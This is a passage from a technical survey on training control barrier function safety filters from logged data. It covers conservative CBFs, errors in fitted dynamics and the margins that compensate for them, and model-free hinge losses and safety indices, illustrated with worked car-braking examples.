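The barrier was safer than the simpler filter and changed the controller's actions about 40% less in the room and 60% less in the corridor, by the paper's measure. A barrier can allow an unusual action when the system is far from the edge of the familiar region, whereas the simpler filter rejects it everywhere. Castañeda and colleagues stress that they cannot guarantee invariance, because training enforces the conditions only at a finite number of points.

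A weakness of the labelling rule is that an unlikely action may lead to an ordinary state. Suppose the gentle driver is 120 m from the wall at 20 m/s. Full braking never occurs in the log, so the method labels the resulting state unsafe. But after 0.1 seconds of full braking, the car is at 118 m and 19.4 m/s, a state the same driver passes through whenever gentle braking begins a few metres earlier. The training data then contain nearly identical states with opposite labels.

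### Conservative CBFs

Tabbara and Sibai lower the scores of unfamiliar states without labelling them unsafe. They call the result a conservative control barrier function, and they train it on a log of both safe and unsafe trajectories. Its loss has six terms. The first two are L_safe and L_unsafe. The third is L_deriv, applied to transitions whose next state is safe. The other three are:

L_descent = average over transitions into unsafe states of [ε + ∇B(x)·(f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) + κ(B(x))]₊

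L_smooth = average over all transitions of |B(x') − B(x)|

L_cons = average over safe states of τ ln Σᵥ exp(B(x̂'ᵥ)/τ)

L_descent is the reverse of L_deriv. It makes the invariance condition fail for logged actions that led to a violation. Without L_descent, the filter could approve an action that caused a logged crash.

L_smooth discourages large changes in B within a single step. Without it, B could be nearly flat on both sides of the boundary and change abruptly between them, so the filter would get little warning from the gradient until it was too late. Smoothness is a particular concern with images. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies barriers derived from a function that marks failures in the latent space. It proves that the bound on the barrier's steepness grows in proportion to the steepness of that function, so a smooth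 barrier needs a smooth failure function.

L_cons is the new idea. At each safe state, the method draws actions v uniformly from the whole action range and uses the fitted model to predict the next state x̂'ᵥ after each. It then lowers a soft maximum of B over these predicted states. A soft maximum is a smooth function that depends mostly on the largest values, and more strongly so when the temperature τ is lower. If two actions lead to states with B values of 0.8 and 0.2, about 70% of the downward push goes to the higher one at τ = 0.7, and more than 99% does at τ = 0.1. Without L_cons, B could be high at a state far from the data because the network extrapolates that way, and the filter would then steer the system towards it.

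When L_cons lowers B at a state that resembles logged safe ones, L_safe raises it again. At an unfamiliar state, little counteracts L_cons, so B falls. In the gentle-driver example, B would stay positive for the car at 118 m and 19.4 m/s because the log contains similar safe states.

The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. It estimates Q, the expected future reward from taking a given action in a given state. To avoid overrating actions that nobody took, it adds a term that lowers a soft maximum of Q over many actions and raises Q for the logged action. Tabbara and Sibai replace Q with the value of B at the next state. Copied directly, the term at each state would be

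τ ln Σᵥ exp(B(x̂'ᵥ)/τ) − B(x')

Training could reduce this difference by raising B at the logged next state x' instead of lowering it elsewhere. That would be a mistake, particularly because the state after a safe one may be a collision. Tabbara and Sibai therefore detach B(x'), so training treats it as a constant. L_cons omits this constant because it has no effect on the gradient. The value of B at logged states depends mainly on the other five terms.

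None of their experiments used all six terms. They left out L_descent and L_smooth in two-dimensional navigation, L_smooth in navigation from images, and L_descent in two locomotion tasks. The paper does not test how much either term contributes.

The method also depends on correct labels. If a car approaching the wall too fast to stop is labeled safe, L_safe raises B there, and L_deriv penalizes any rapid fall in B until the last step before the crash. All six terms can then be small even if B stays positive until the car is almost touching the wall. Tabbara and Sibai suggest methods based on dynamic programming for logs that have a constraint function but no safety labels.

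### Navigation results

In the navigation tests, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle. One version gave the filter the robot's position, and the other gave it only an image from above. Tabbara and Sibai paired each filter with three controllers. Two were behaviour cloning policies, one trained on the whole log and one only on its safe trajectories. The third was a simple controller that headed for the goal. They ran each pair 500 times in the position version and 50 times in the image version. The table shows averages over the controllers. "Success" means reaching the goal, even if the robot hit the obstacle on the way.

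| Filter | Collisions, position | Success, position | Collisions, images | Success, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 94.9% | 29.0% | 95.0% |
| Plain neural CBF | 0% | 93.5% | 14.0% | 60.0% |
| Conservative CBF | 0% | 93.1% | 1.3% | 79.3% |
| In-distribution barrier | 34.5% | 5.8% | 34.7% | 96.0% |

The plain neural CBF uses the same loss without L_cons. When the filter was given the robot's position, the plain version already prevented every collision, so L_cons could not reduce collisions further. With images instead, adding L_cons cut the collision rate from 14.0% to 1.3%, and the robot reached the goal more often.

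The averages in the first row leave out the goal-seeking controller, which Tabbara and Sibai did not run without a filter. For the two behaviour cloning policies alone, the collision rate with images was 29% without a filter, 11% with the plain CBF and 0% with the conservative one. The success rates were 95%, 73% and 90%. The conservative filter is still clearly the best when the comparison uses the same policies, although each percentage comes from only a hundred runs.

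Detaching B(x') was essential with images. When Tabbara and Sibai let training raise it, the average collision rate rose from 1.3% to 46.7%. For the two behaviour cloning policies, the rate was 29%, the same as with no filter.

These tests are easier than driving towards a wall. The robot's input is its velocity, so it can stop or turn at once and avoid a collision from any state outside the obstacle. The labels also include a generous margin, since a state counts as safe only if it is at least 3 units from the obstacle's edge. In the position version, the experimenters solved the QP without speed limits and then rescaled the result to the robot's top speed. Rescaling keeps the direction of the QP solution, but the final action may no longer satisfy the invariance condition.

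The in-distribution barrier did far worse here than in its own paper. Tabbara and Sibai attribute its failure in the position version to conflicting labels. In that version, the logged trajectories lie close together, so a state reached by an unlikely action on one trajectory often coincides with a safe state on another. Images from different trajectories overlap less, so their labels conflict less often.

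The method is also sensitive to the threshold p. With a large value such as 0.1, many random actions count as unlikely, and the barrier can give every state the same score unless the experimenter also adjusts the weights and margins of the other penalties. The best threshold can depend on network size. On a simulated hopping robot, p = 10⁻⁸ gave the lowest of three average costs with a medium-sized network, but p = 0.1 gave the lowest with a larger one. The conservative CBF also requires tuning τ and the weight of L_cons, but in the position version it separated the obstacle from the logged safe states at every weight tried.

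Tayal and colleagues ran all three methods on a different task, in which a simulated car had to avoid a fixed obstacle, and found much smaller differences. A behaviour cloning policy was safe in 48.9% of episodes on its own, 92.5% with a plain neural CBF, 92.9% with the in-distribution barrier and 93.6% with the conservative CBF. They describe conservative CBFs as overly cautious, but in their results the conservative CBF had the largest safe set of the three. The choice of method mattered less here than having a filter, and the conservative CBF's large advantage with images may not carry over to other tasks.

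### Relying on the model where it is weakest

L_cons is meant to protect against unfamiliar states, but it finds them with a model fitted to familiar ones. Its actions come from the whole range, so with the gentle driver's log, about 70% of them would involve harder braking than any in the log. This is why Tayal and colleagues don't use the fitted model to train the barrier.

Overoptimistic predictions are most dangerous when training searches for the best action. L_cons uses predictions only to lower B, so an error is more likely to make the filter too cautious. Some errors may have little effect, because the filter uses the same model. When L_cons lowers B at the predicted result of an action, the filter becomes more likely to reject that action, whether or not the prediction was right.

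A wrong prediction can still mean that L_cons never lowers B at a dangerous state. Suppose every turn in the log is gentle, and a sharp turn would make the car skid. The fitted model extrapolates from the gentle turns and predicts a tighter turn with no skid. L_cons then lowers B for cars in tight turns, but not for skidding cars. If the car does skid, perhaps on a wet road, the value of B depends on how the network extrapolates.

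## How do errors in the fitted dynamics break the derivative condition?

A safety filter with a fitted model checks the invariance condition using f̂ and ĝ, but the system moves according to f and g. The true rate of change of the barrier is the estimated rate plus an error:

dB/dt = ∇B·(f̂ + ĝu) + ∇B·[(f − f̂) + (g − ĝ)u]

The filter can compute only the first term. If the second term is negative, an action can pass the filter's test and still let B fall too fast. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody can verify whether an action satisfies the condition when the second term is unknown.

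Suppose that someone knows a bound on each model error: ‖f − f̂‖ is at most ε_f, and ‖g − ĝ‖ is at most ε_g. The second term is then never below −‖∇B‖(ε_f + ε_g‖u‖), so the filter can allow for the worst case by requiring a margin of that size:

∇B·(f̂ + ĝu) + κ(B) ≥ ‖∇B‖(ε_f + ε_g‖u‖)

Any action that passes this stricter test also satisfies the true condition. With several inputs, the term in ‖u‖ is not linear, so the filter has to solve a second-order cone program, which is still convex but takes longer to solve than a QP.

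### Steep barriers and misjudged actions

The margin is proportional to the gradient of B, so a steep barrier magnifies model errors. For the car, the slope of B = d − v²/12 with respect to speed is −v/6. If the model's deceleration is off by 0.3 m/s², the estimated rate of change of B is off by 1 m/s at a speed of 20 m/s, but only 0.1 m/s at 2 m/s.

Errors in the fitted dynamics do more harm when B is steep compared with its own values. Multiplying B by ten makes no difference when κ is linear, because it multiplies every term in the condition by ten. Suppose a network's output runs from 1 in safe states to −1 in unsafe ones, and κ(B) equals B per second, so the output may never fall by more than 1 per second. If the change from 1 to −1 happens over 20 m, an error of 0.5 m/s in the predicted closing speed shifts the estimated rate by 0.05 per second. If the same change happens over 1 m,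 the shift is 1 per second, as large as the fastest fall the condition allows.

At a given state, an error in f shifts the barrier's estimated rate of change by the same amount for every action. The filter may brake too little, but it still ranks the actions correctly. The effect of an error in g grows with the size of the action, so it is largest when the filter intervenes most strongly. It can also reverse the ranking. When a car with a trailer drives forwards, steering left takes the trailer left, but in reverse it swings the trailer right. A model fitted only to forward driving may predict the forward pattern in reverse. A filter that used this model to keep a reversing trailer away from a post would steer the trailer towards it, and would steer harder as the post got closer.

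The filter's optimization makes these errors more harmful because it changes the proposed action as little as possible. Whenever the filter intervenes, the chosen action only just satisfies the estimated condition. If the model overestimates how strongly the car can brake, the action violates the true condition by the full amount of the error. Underestimating the braking at another moment only makes the car brake more than necessary, which doesn't undo the violation.

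With several inputs, the filter also uses too much of any input whose effect the model overestimates. Suppose that one unit of braking and one unit of steering each raise the rate of B by 1, but the model gives steering an effect of 3. To raise the rate by 10, the filter chooses the smallest correction that suffices under the model, which is 1 unit of braking and 3 of steering, but this raises the true rate by only 4.

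### What the log leaves open

A log with little variety in its actions is a poor basis for estimating g. If the brake is at 0.3 in every entry, the log shows a constant deceleration of 1.8 m/s². The true dynamics fit these data, but so do two wrong models:

| Model | Deceleration without braking | Added by full braking | Predicted at 0.3 | Predicted at full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0 | 6 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
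| Too much drag | 1.2 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Car speeds up by itself | −0.6 | 8 | 1.8 | 7.4 |

All figures are in m/s². All three models have zero prediction error on the log, and the error stays zero on held-out entries because those entries come from the same driver.

Varying the brake from state to state may not help separate f̂ from ĝ. If the driver's braking is a fixed function of distance and speed, each state appears with only one action, so flexible networks for f̂ and ĝ can split the observed deceleration between them differently at every state.

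*Synthesizing Safety Controllers for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2022) states that the set of linear systems that could have produced the data is unbounded unless the recorded inputs vary enough, a requirement known as persistency of excitation. The paper proposes recording for longer, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset.

A log still narrows the range of possible models. In *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty* (2020), each recorded state, input and rate of change restricts the combined error in f and g at that point. Bounds on how quickly the errors vary between states extend these restrictions to nearby states. The controller then solves a convex problem to search for an action that works for every model compatible with the data. For the driver who always brakes at 0.3, the restrictions would determine the effect of that setting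 but leave the effect of full braking unconstrained.

### Rates from snapshots

A log records states at separate instants, so the learner has to estimate rates of change from differences such as (x' − x)/Δt. This introduces an error even when the data are perfect. For example, a braking car covers 0.1v − 0.03u metres in a 0.1-second step, because it slows down during the step. A model of the form x + (f̂ + ĝu)Δt reproduces the step exactly if ĝ is (0.3, −6), but the true g is (0, −6). In this model, the brake changes the distance directly, rather than only through the speed.

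The plain distance d now looks like a barrier that the brake can influence, since L_ĝ B is 0.3 instead of 0. A filter with no limit on the brake might respond with a very large value of u. The error has a smaller effect on the correct barrier. Full braking at 20 m/s seems to raise B at 0.3 m/s, although it really holds B constant.

Shorter steps reduce this error but amplify sensor noise. A distance error of 1 cm becomes a speed error of 0.1 m/s over a 0.1-second step and 1 m/s over a 0.01-second step. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) assigns each measured rate to the average of the states at the start and end of the step, instead of to the starting state. For a car with constant deceleration, this removes the error in the distance rate, because the average speed over a step is the mean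 of the speeds at its ends.

### Weaker brakes than the model predicts

So far, the barrier has been correct and only the filter's estimate of its rate of change has been wrong. If the barrier also comes from the fitted model, the model's error affects both the barrier and that estimate.

Suppose the model puts the maximum deceleration at 8 m/s² instead of the true 6. The barrier based on this model is B = d − v²/16. At 20 m/s and 25 m from the wall, B is exactly 0, so the car seems to be at the edge of the safe set with just enough room to stop. Under full braking, the estimated and true rates of B are:

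estimated: −20 + (20/8) × 8 = 0

true: −20 + (20/8) × 6 = −5 m/s

The filter applies full braking and finds the condition satisfied. The car needs 33.3 m to stop and hits the wall at 10 m/s.

Adding a margin to the filter doesn't help at this point. If the engineer knows the model's exact error, 5u, and subtracts it from the estimated rate, the condition becomes −20 + 15u ≥ 0, which requires a brake of at least 1.33. No available action satisfies this condition because the state is not viable.

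Many filters include a slack variable for such cases, which lets them violate the condition at a high penalty instead of returning no action. Tayal and colleagues use one and report that it stayed close to zero in their experiments. This suggests that their filter met the estimated condition, but it may still have violated the true one. In the car example without a margin, the slack is still zero at 25 m, when the crash is already unavoidable. It becomes positive only afterwards, as B falls below zero despite full braking.

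A margin helps earlier in the approach. Suppose the driver coasts towards the wall at 20 m/s and leaves all the braking to the filter, with κ(B) equal to B per second. With or without the margin, the filter starts to brake 45 m from the wall. Without the margin, the car hits the wall at about 6 m/s. With the exact margin, the filter brakes harder from the start, but 13.4 m from the wall it needs more than full braking. The car is then travelling at 12.8 m/s and needs 13.6 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.6 m/s. Halving κ would start the braking at 65 m and prevent this crash. A car that begins 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s would still crash, even though the barrier marks that state as safe.

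The barrier therefore has to be relearned, either with the correct deceleration or with the lowest deceleration that the data allow. Much of the work on model error does not address this problem. Taylor and colleagues assume that a barrier valid for the model is also valid for the true system, and so do Castañeda, Choi and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues argue that this follows if the true system has the same actuation capability as the model. But their definition of a CBF places no limit on the input, so the barrier would count as valid even for the car with weak brakes, since a brake input of 1.33 would supply the missing deceleration.

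### When a small error does little harm

If the barrier is valid and the system has control to spare, a small error in the rate causes only a small violation. Let κ(B) = αB, where α is now a rate per second, and suppose the true rate falls short of the condition by at most δ:

dB/dt ≥ −αB − δ

The shifted function B + δ/α then satisfies the ordinary invariance condition. A system that starts with B ≥ 0 therefore stays in the slightly larger set where B ≥ −δ/α.

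Suppose a car has a speed limit of 25 m/s, with B = 25 − v, and the model leaves out a downhill slope that adds 0.5 m/s² to the car's acceleration. If the driver lets the car roll, it settles at 25.5 m/s with α = 1 per second and at 25.1 m/s with α = 5 per second. A larger α reduces the excess speed, but it also lets the car approach the limit faster and makes the filter react more sharply.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018) call this property input-to-state safety in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. The definition in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) requires the enlarged set to grow with the size of the disturbance and shrink back to the original safe set when the disturbance is zero.

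A designer can limit the enlargement by making the filter stricter. If a disturbance of at most M adds to the input, adding ‖L_g B‖²/ε to the required rate ensures that B never falls below −εM²/(4α). A small ε gives a tight bound but makes the filter strict everywhere. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) lets ε vary with B, so the filter can be strict near the edge and less strict further inside. An error in g counts as a bounded disturbance only if the inputs are bounded.

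All these results require the filter to remain feasible when B is slightly negative. The speed limit meets this requirement because the brakes have plenty of force left at 25.5 m/s, but the wall barrier d − v²/12 does not. At B = 0, the car already needs full braking to keep B from falling, so it cannot raise B once B is negative. With the more cautious barrier d − v²/8, full braking raises B at a rate of v/2, which leaves room to recover from errors. However, a car at 20 m/s then has to start an emergency stop 50 m from the wall instead of 33 m.

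### Correcting the rate

Taylor and colleagues learn only the error in the model's predicted rate of change of B, rather than improving the whole model. They fit â(x)·u + b̂(x) to the difference between the observed and predicted rates, then add it to the filter's estimate. This correction is a single number for each state and action, however many state variables the system has.

In the simulation, the Segway's mass and electrical parameters differed by up to 15% from those in the filter's model, and B fell below zero twice. After ten experiments, each of which added data for the next correction, the filter kept B above zero. On the physical Segway, data from three runs noticeably improved safety.

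Someone with only an offline dataset could fit this correction just once, and it would be reliable only for actions like those in the dataset. Taylor and colleagues collect new data in each run, but they still blend the corrected filter with the old one at first because the correction may be inaccurate in new regions.

### Margins from Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which grows away from the data. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues use one to predict the error in the rate of B, and require

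estimated rate + μ − βσ + κ(B) ≥ 0

where β sets how many standard deviations of safety margin to keep. They choose the process so that μ is linear in the action and σ² is quadratic, which makes the filter a second-order cone program. Where the log contains little variety in its actions, σ rises steeply with u, so the filter automatically distrusts strong actions.

This can leave the filter with no acceptable action. The paper proves that the condition has a solution if, in some direction, the benefit of a stronger input grows faster than the uncertainty about it. With the gentle driver's log, uncertainty about full braking may well grow faster than the predicted benefit. The filter would then have no acceptable way to stop the car, even though full braking is the right response.

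The theoretical β is also very large. For 1,000 data points and a failure probability of 5%, the paper's formula gives a β of about 540, even if the term for how much can be learned from the data is as low as 1. A margin of 540 standard deviations would rule out almost everything. The guarantee also requires a known bound on how complicated the true error can be, which cannot be derived from the log.

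Estimating σ from the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks takes less computation, but networks trained on the same log can all predict nearly the same wrong deceleration. σ is then small, which leaves almost no margin for the error.

*Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) deals with an infeasible filter by experimenting on the live system. The filter normally subtracts the uncertainty from the estimated rate. When no action passes, it adds the uncertainty instead and takes the action with the highest result. Either B rises or the measurement reduces the uncertainty. The paper proves that, with high probability, the filter becomes feasible again before the system reaches the edge of the safe set, provided measurements are frequent enough.

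A cruise-control simulation started with only ten data points and allowed a new measurement every hundred-thousandth of a second. The filter was often infeasible for the first six seconds, but B never fell below zero. The proof requires a known barrier with some control in reserve at every state, so it would not cover the car with weak brakes. The margin also uses the steepest gradient of B anywhere, so one steep spot in a learned barrier would make the filter more conservative everywhere.

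### Margins from held-out errors

Conformal prediction sets the margin without assuming a form for the error. It measures the model's error on each transition in a held-out calibration set and uses a high quantile of these errors.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to a model that expands the state into a longer list of features whose changes are approximately linear. Their barrier is a linear function of these features plus a constant, so they measure only the part of the prediction error that affects B. If ρ is the resulting margin, the filter requires

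B(x̂') ≥ (1 − α)B(x) + ρ

with α as in the discrete-time condition. Suppose the calibration set has N transitions and the designer accepts a failure probability of p per step. The margin is then the k-th smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − p) rounded up. A new error exceeds this margin with probability at most p.

This holds only if the new transition comes from the same distribution as the calibration set. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that changing the policy generally breaks this assumption. In an offline setting, the filter changes the policy, so errors measured during gentle braking, for example, do not bound the error under full braking.

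Long runs also require a lot of data. Kushwaha and Biron consider 1,000 steps with two barriers and an overall failure probability of 2%, which leaves a probability of 0.00001 for each barrier at each step. With 2,000 calibration transitions, k is 2,001, which exceeds the number of calibration errors, so the method sets the margin to infinity. No action can satisfy the resulting constraint, because the infinite margin is on its right-hand side, although the paper calls it "trivially satisfied". A finite margin would require about 100,000 transitions.

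Kushwaha and Biron's experiments used a high quantile without this long-run guarantee. The filter produced no violations on two cart-pole tasks. On simulated walking and running robots, the prediction errors were larger, the filter often needed slack, and it reduced violations in only some tests. The size of ρ is known before training starts, and they propose using it as a warning that a filter may not work.

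*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the calibration set up to date by collecting it during operation and giving recent errors more weight. The method adds a learned disturbance d(x), such as wind, to a known model. Because this disturbance does not depend on the action, the method isn't designed for errors in g, such as misjudged brakes.

They compare two ways to calculate the margin. The simpler one estimates the disturbance from differences between successive states and ignores the error this introduces. The stricter one accounts for that error, using bounds on how quickly the disturbance and the trajectory can change. In one simulation, a robot tried to follow a path inside a round obstacle while a disturbance pulled it towards the obstacle, so the best it could do was stay close to the surface. It kept an average distance of 1.10 m with the stricter margin, compared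 with 0.16 m with the simpler one when the model learned during the run and 0.05 m when the model was trained beforehand.

None of these versions collided in ten trials, although Pan and colleagues aimed for a margin that would be large enough only 60% of the time in the simulations. They chose that target because a higher one made the robot too cautious at the start. The robot probably avoided collisions because most errors beyond the margin were small and the filter had enough control in reserve to recover from them. Pan and colleagues raised the target to 90% for flights of a real quadrotor in strong wind.

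### How much does a fitted model cost in practice?

Tayal and colleagues measured the effect of fitted dynamics on their obstacle-avoidance task, in which a simulated Dubins car moves at constant speed and can only steer. Because their method, V-OCBF, trains the barrier without a dynamics model, they could change the filter's dynamics model without changing the barrier. For comparison, they also trained a barrier with the fitted dynamics.

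| Barrier training | Dynamics in the filter | Model error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model | True | 0 | 99.52% |
| Without a model | Fitted | 0.015 | 98.28% |
| Without a model | Fitted, half the training | 0.029 | 97.03% |
| Without a model | Fitted, a quarter of the training | 0.045 | 96.32% |
| With fitted dynamics | Fitted | not given | 94.64% |

Using fitted dynamics in the filter raised the share of unsafe episodes from 0.48% to 1.72%. Using them in barrier training as well raised it to 5.36%. This agrees with the wrong-brake example, where the filter could not compensate for a bad barrier. Tripling the error of the filter's model only about doubled the share of unsafe episodes, to 3.68%.

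Tayal and colleagues attribute the worse result in the last row to the model's predictions for actions outside the dataset. That explanation is doubtful here, because they drew the steering commands in the log at random from the whole permitted range. Small prediction errors that build up during training, or other differences between the two training methods, could also explain the worse result.

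This is also an easy test, because the random steering shows the effect of the input clearly and that effect is the same in every state of a Dubins car. A log from one cautious driver would give a much poorer estimate of g, and the gap between the true and fitted dynamics could be far larger.

Tayal and colleagues also ran a test that they present as a check of robustness to errors in the dynamics. They added random noise to the filter's chosen action and left the model unchanged. With noise of up to 20% of the possible control action, the share of safe episodes fell only from 98.28% to 97.94%. The three other learned barriers they tested were just as insensitive to the noise.

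This is weak evidence about a biased model, because the noise averages to zero and changes at every step. An emergency stop from 20 m/s takes about 33 steps of 0.1 seconds. If the brake noise is independent at each step and has a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over the stop has a standard deviation of only about 0.035. But the car with misjudged brakes gets 25% less deceleration than the model predicts at every step.

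## Can the barrier inequality be imposed on logged transitions without a model?

The discrete-time invariance condition, B(x') ≥ (1 − α)B(x), compares the barrier at two successive states, and every logged transition contains both. A learner can therefore test the condition on the log without predicting anything:

L_inv = average over logged transitions of [(1 − α)B(x) − B(x')]₊

This hinge loss replaces L_deriv, the penalty that used f̂ and ĝ. The sign penalties L_safe and L_unsafe stay.

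In one logged transition, the car is at 8 m and 9 m/s with the brake at 0.9, and 0.1 seconds later it is at 7.13 m and 8.46 m/s. These two recorded states are enough to check the condition for a given B, here with α = 0.1. If B is the plain distance d, it falls from 8 to 7.13, below the required 7.2, so L_inv penalizes the transition. If B is d − v²/12, it falls from 1.25 to 1.16, which is still above the required 1.125.

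Training changes only the parameters of B, and software can always compute the gradient of B with respect to them. Qin and colleagues needed a fitted model only because they also trained a controller. The hinge loss also avoids the error of estimating rates of change from snapshots, because it applies the condition directly to the recorded steps.

### A certificate for one driver

L_inv does not include the action, so deleting the brake column from the log would not change the trained barrier. Training shows only that B fell slowly enough with the logged driver in control.

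Luo and Ma separate two uses of a barrier along these lines. A barrier certificate applies to a system whose policy is fixed, and shows that this policy never leaves the set. A CBF helps a controller find safe actions, so a loss for a CBF would use the best next state that any action can reach:

[(1 − α)B(x) − maxᵤ B(x'ᵤ)]₊

where x'ᵤ is the state that follows action u. L_inv has the logged next state in place of the maximum.

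If the condition held under the behaviour policy at every state in the set, B would also be a CBF, because the policy's action would be the one the definition requires. But the log covers only the states the policy visited, so it can't show that the condition holds across the whole set. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) warns that a learned barrier's condition may appear to hold on the training data but fail elsewhere, and proposes to keep testing it while the system runs. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) bounds the probability that a certificate fails on another sampled trajectory, but this guarantee may not carry over to a filtered controller, which produces a different kind of trajectory.

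Like L_deriv, L_inv can penalize a valid barrier, such as d − v²/12 for the car. Suppose the gentle driver, who always brakes at 0.3, is 1.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, which leaves enough room to stop. Over the next step, B falls from 0.87 to 0.73, but the condition requires at least 0.78. The loss penalizes B, although harder braking would have satisfied the condition. Setting α = 1 would remove this penalty, but the filter would then intervene only at the last moment.

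*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how to grow the safe set in the related case of functions that add up future costs: evaluate a policy, use the result to choose a better one, and repeat until the set is as large as the system allows. Each round requires evaluating a policy that did not produce the log. A Bellman-type recursion aims to find this largest set from recorded data alone by computing the best outcome rather than the outcome under the policy that produced the log.

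### What to do with a crash

Suppose the log contains a drive that ended in the wall. If all its transitions are kept in L_inv, satisfying the condition oddly requires a worse score the further the car is from the crash. The condition holds on each step only if B(x) ≤ B(x')/(1 − α). With α = 0.1 and B = −1 at the crash, B must be −1.11 or lower one step earlier, −2.9 or lower ten steps earlier and −194 or lower fifty steps earlier.

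Applying the hinge only where B is positive would prevent this runaway, but the loss would still push B below zero along the whole drive. That is correct for a certificate, because this driver did crash from all those states. It is wrong for a CBF, because a car coasting at 20 m/s is still 100 m away five seconds before impact and could easily stop. The early states probably also have safe labels, so L_safe pushes B up there while L_inv pushes it down, and the outcome depends on the loss weights.

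Leaving out the final step, as Tabbara and Sibai do with L_deriv, creates the opposite problem, because the sixteen or so doomed entries before it still count as safe. If B is 1 at the first of these, the hinge penalizes any value below 0.19 sixteen steps later, just before the car hits the wall.

Another possibility is to turn the hinge around, as Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, do for a simulated four-legged robot. They label a state unsafe if the robot fell within the next H steps. For transitions from safe states they use the ordinary hinge. For the others, with the safety threshold set at zero, the penalty becomes

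[B(x') − (1 − α)B(x)]₊

With α = 0.1, a state at −1 may be followed by one at −0.9 but not by one at −0.5. B can creep towards zero but never cross it, so a doomed robot can't seem to recover. (The paper's text asks for B to fall on these steps, but its formula allows this small rise.)

Ju and colleagues give less weight to an unsafe label when the fall is further away, because they consider such labels less reliable. They also keep safe and unsafe transitions in separate pools and draw from both in a fixed ratio, so that training includes enough of the rare falls. Both techniques would work with a fixed log. But the labels depend on the policy, since a state counts as unsafe if the robot fell, even if better footwork would have prevented the fall. Ju and colleagues kept collecting data as their policy improved, so new labels reflected the better footwork. A window of 25 steps, or half a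 second, worked best, and 50 steps tended to do worse. The version of their barrier that depends only on the state also needs the simulator's equations to choose actions.

### Safety indices

A different line of research designs most of the barrier by hand and leaves a few numbers to be chosen. A safety index φ combines a constraint value with its rate of change. The sign runs the other way here: high φ means danger, and φ ≤ 0 is safe, so −φ plays the part of B. For a robot at distance d from an obstacle, Zhao, He and Liu (2021), in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, use

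φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k·(rate of change of d)

where d_min is the smallest permitted distance and σ, n and k are positive numbers to choose. A robot that is closing in quickly gets a high index even when it is still far away. Each action must then satisfy

φ(x') ≤ max(φ(x) − η, 0)

The index has to fall by at least η in a step when it is well above zero, but once it is below zero, it only has to stay there. Inside the safe set this is the same as the barrier condition with α = 1, and outside it the rule forces the state steadily back toward the set.

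The parameters decide whether some action can always meet this requirement. Zhao and colleagues prove that one can, for η = 0 and very short time steps, if

n(σ + d_minⁿ + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ a_max / v_max

where v_max is the highest approach speed and a_max the strongest deceleration. For the car, let σ and d_min be zero. With n = 1 and a top speed of 20 m/s, k must be at least 3.3 seconds, so the car has to stay 67 m away at top speed. With n = ½, the rule reduces to k² ≥ 1/(2a_max), which is 1/12, or a k of about 0.29. The safe set is then d ≥ v²/12, exactly the true braking distance.

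So applying the rule requires knowing how hard the car can brake, but not its equations of motion. Estimating the maximum braking from the gentle driver's log would make the index far too cautious, and using a value above the true 6 m/s² would make it unsafe.

### Asking a simulator about other actions

Once Zhao and colleagues have an index, they have to search for an action that satisfies the condition, because they have no formula for the permitted actions. The algorithm starts from the learned policy's proposed action and moves outwards in several directions, lengthening its steps until it finds a permitted action. It then locates the edge of the permitted region by repeated halving and picks the point on the edge closest to the proposal. If that fails, it starts again from actions spread over the whole range.

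To test a candidate action, the algorithm queries a simulator for the next state. A fixed log can't replace the simulator, because it gives one next state for one action, and the search needs the results of many different actions from the robot's current state. "Model-free" here means that nobody has to write down the equations. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the longer version of the work, say that the simulator could be a neural network trained on data. With only a log, the simulator would have to be learned from data, which would bring back the errors of fitted dynamics. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, but it builds the training set by sampling actions at chosen states until it finds one that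 satisfies its condition, which a fixed log doesn't allow either.

With a simulator, the filter had no violations in the 2021 experiments on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around hazards. It kept about 95% of the reward of the safe reinforcement learning methods it was compared with, which violated the constraints despite having a cost budget of zero. Searching in ten directions instead of three raised the return by about a third, and simulation took 98% of the computing time.

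One comparison method learned its safety model from offline data, assuming that the next cost is a linear function of the action. It failed to reduce violations during training. Zhao and colleagues blame the robots' strongly nonlinear motion and the use of the raw cost, which doesn't ensure that a safe action exists. To illustrate the second problem, they picked an unsafe state at random and showed that no action could lower an index based on distance alone, just as no brake setting affects the rate of B = d for the car.

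### Learning the index together with the policy

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, learn σ, n and k instead of deriving them from the brakes. Their loss is a hinge on transitions again:

average over states of [φ(x') − max(φ(x) − η, 0)]₊

In the theory, the policy that leads from x to x' is the best safe policy for the current index. This matters because if even that policy cannot lower the index, the index is wrong and its parameters should change. When a worse policy fails to lower the index, the cause may be the policy instead.

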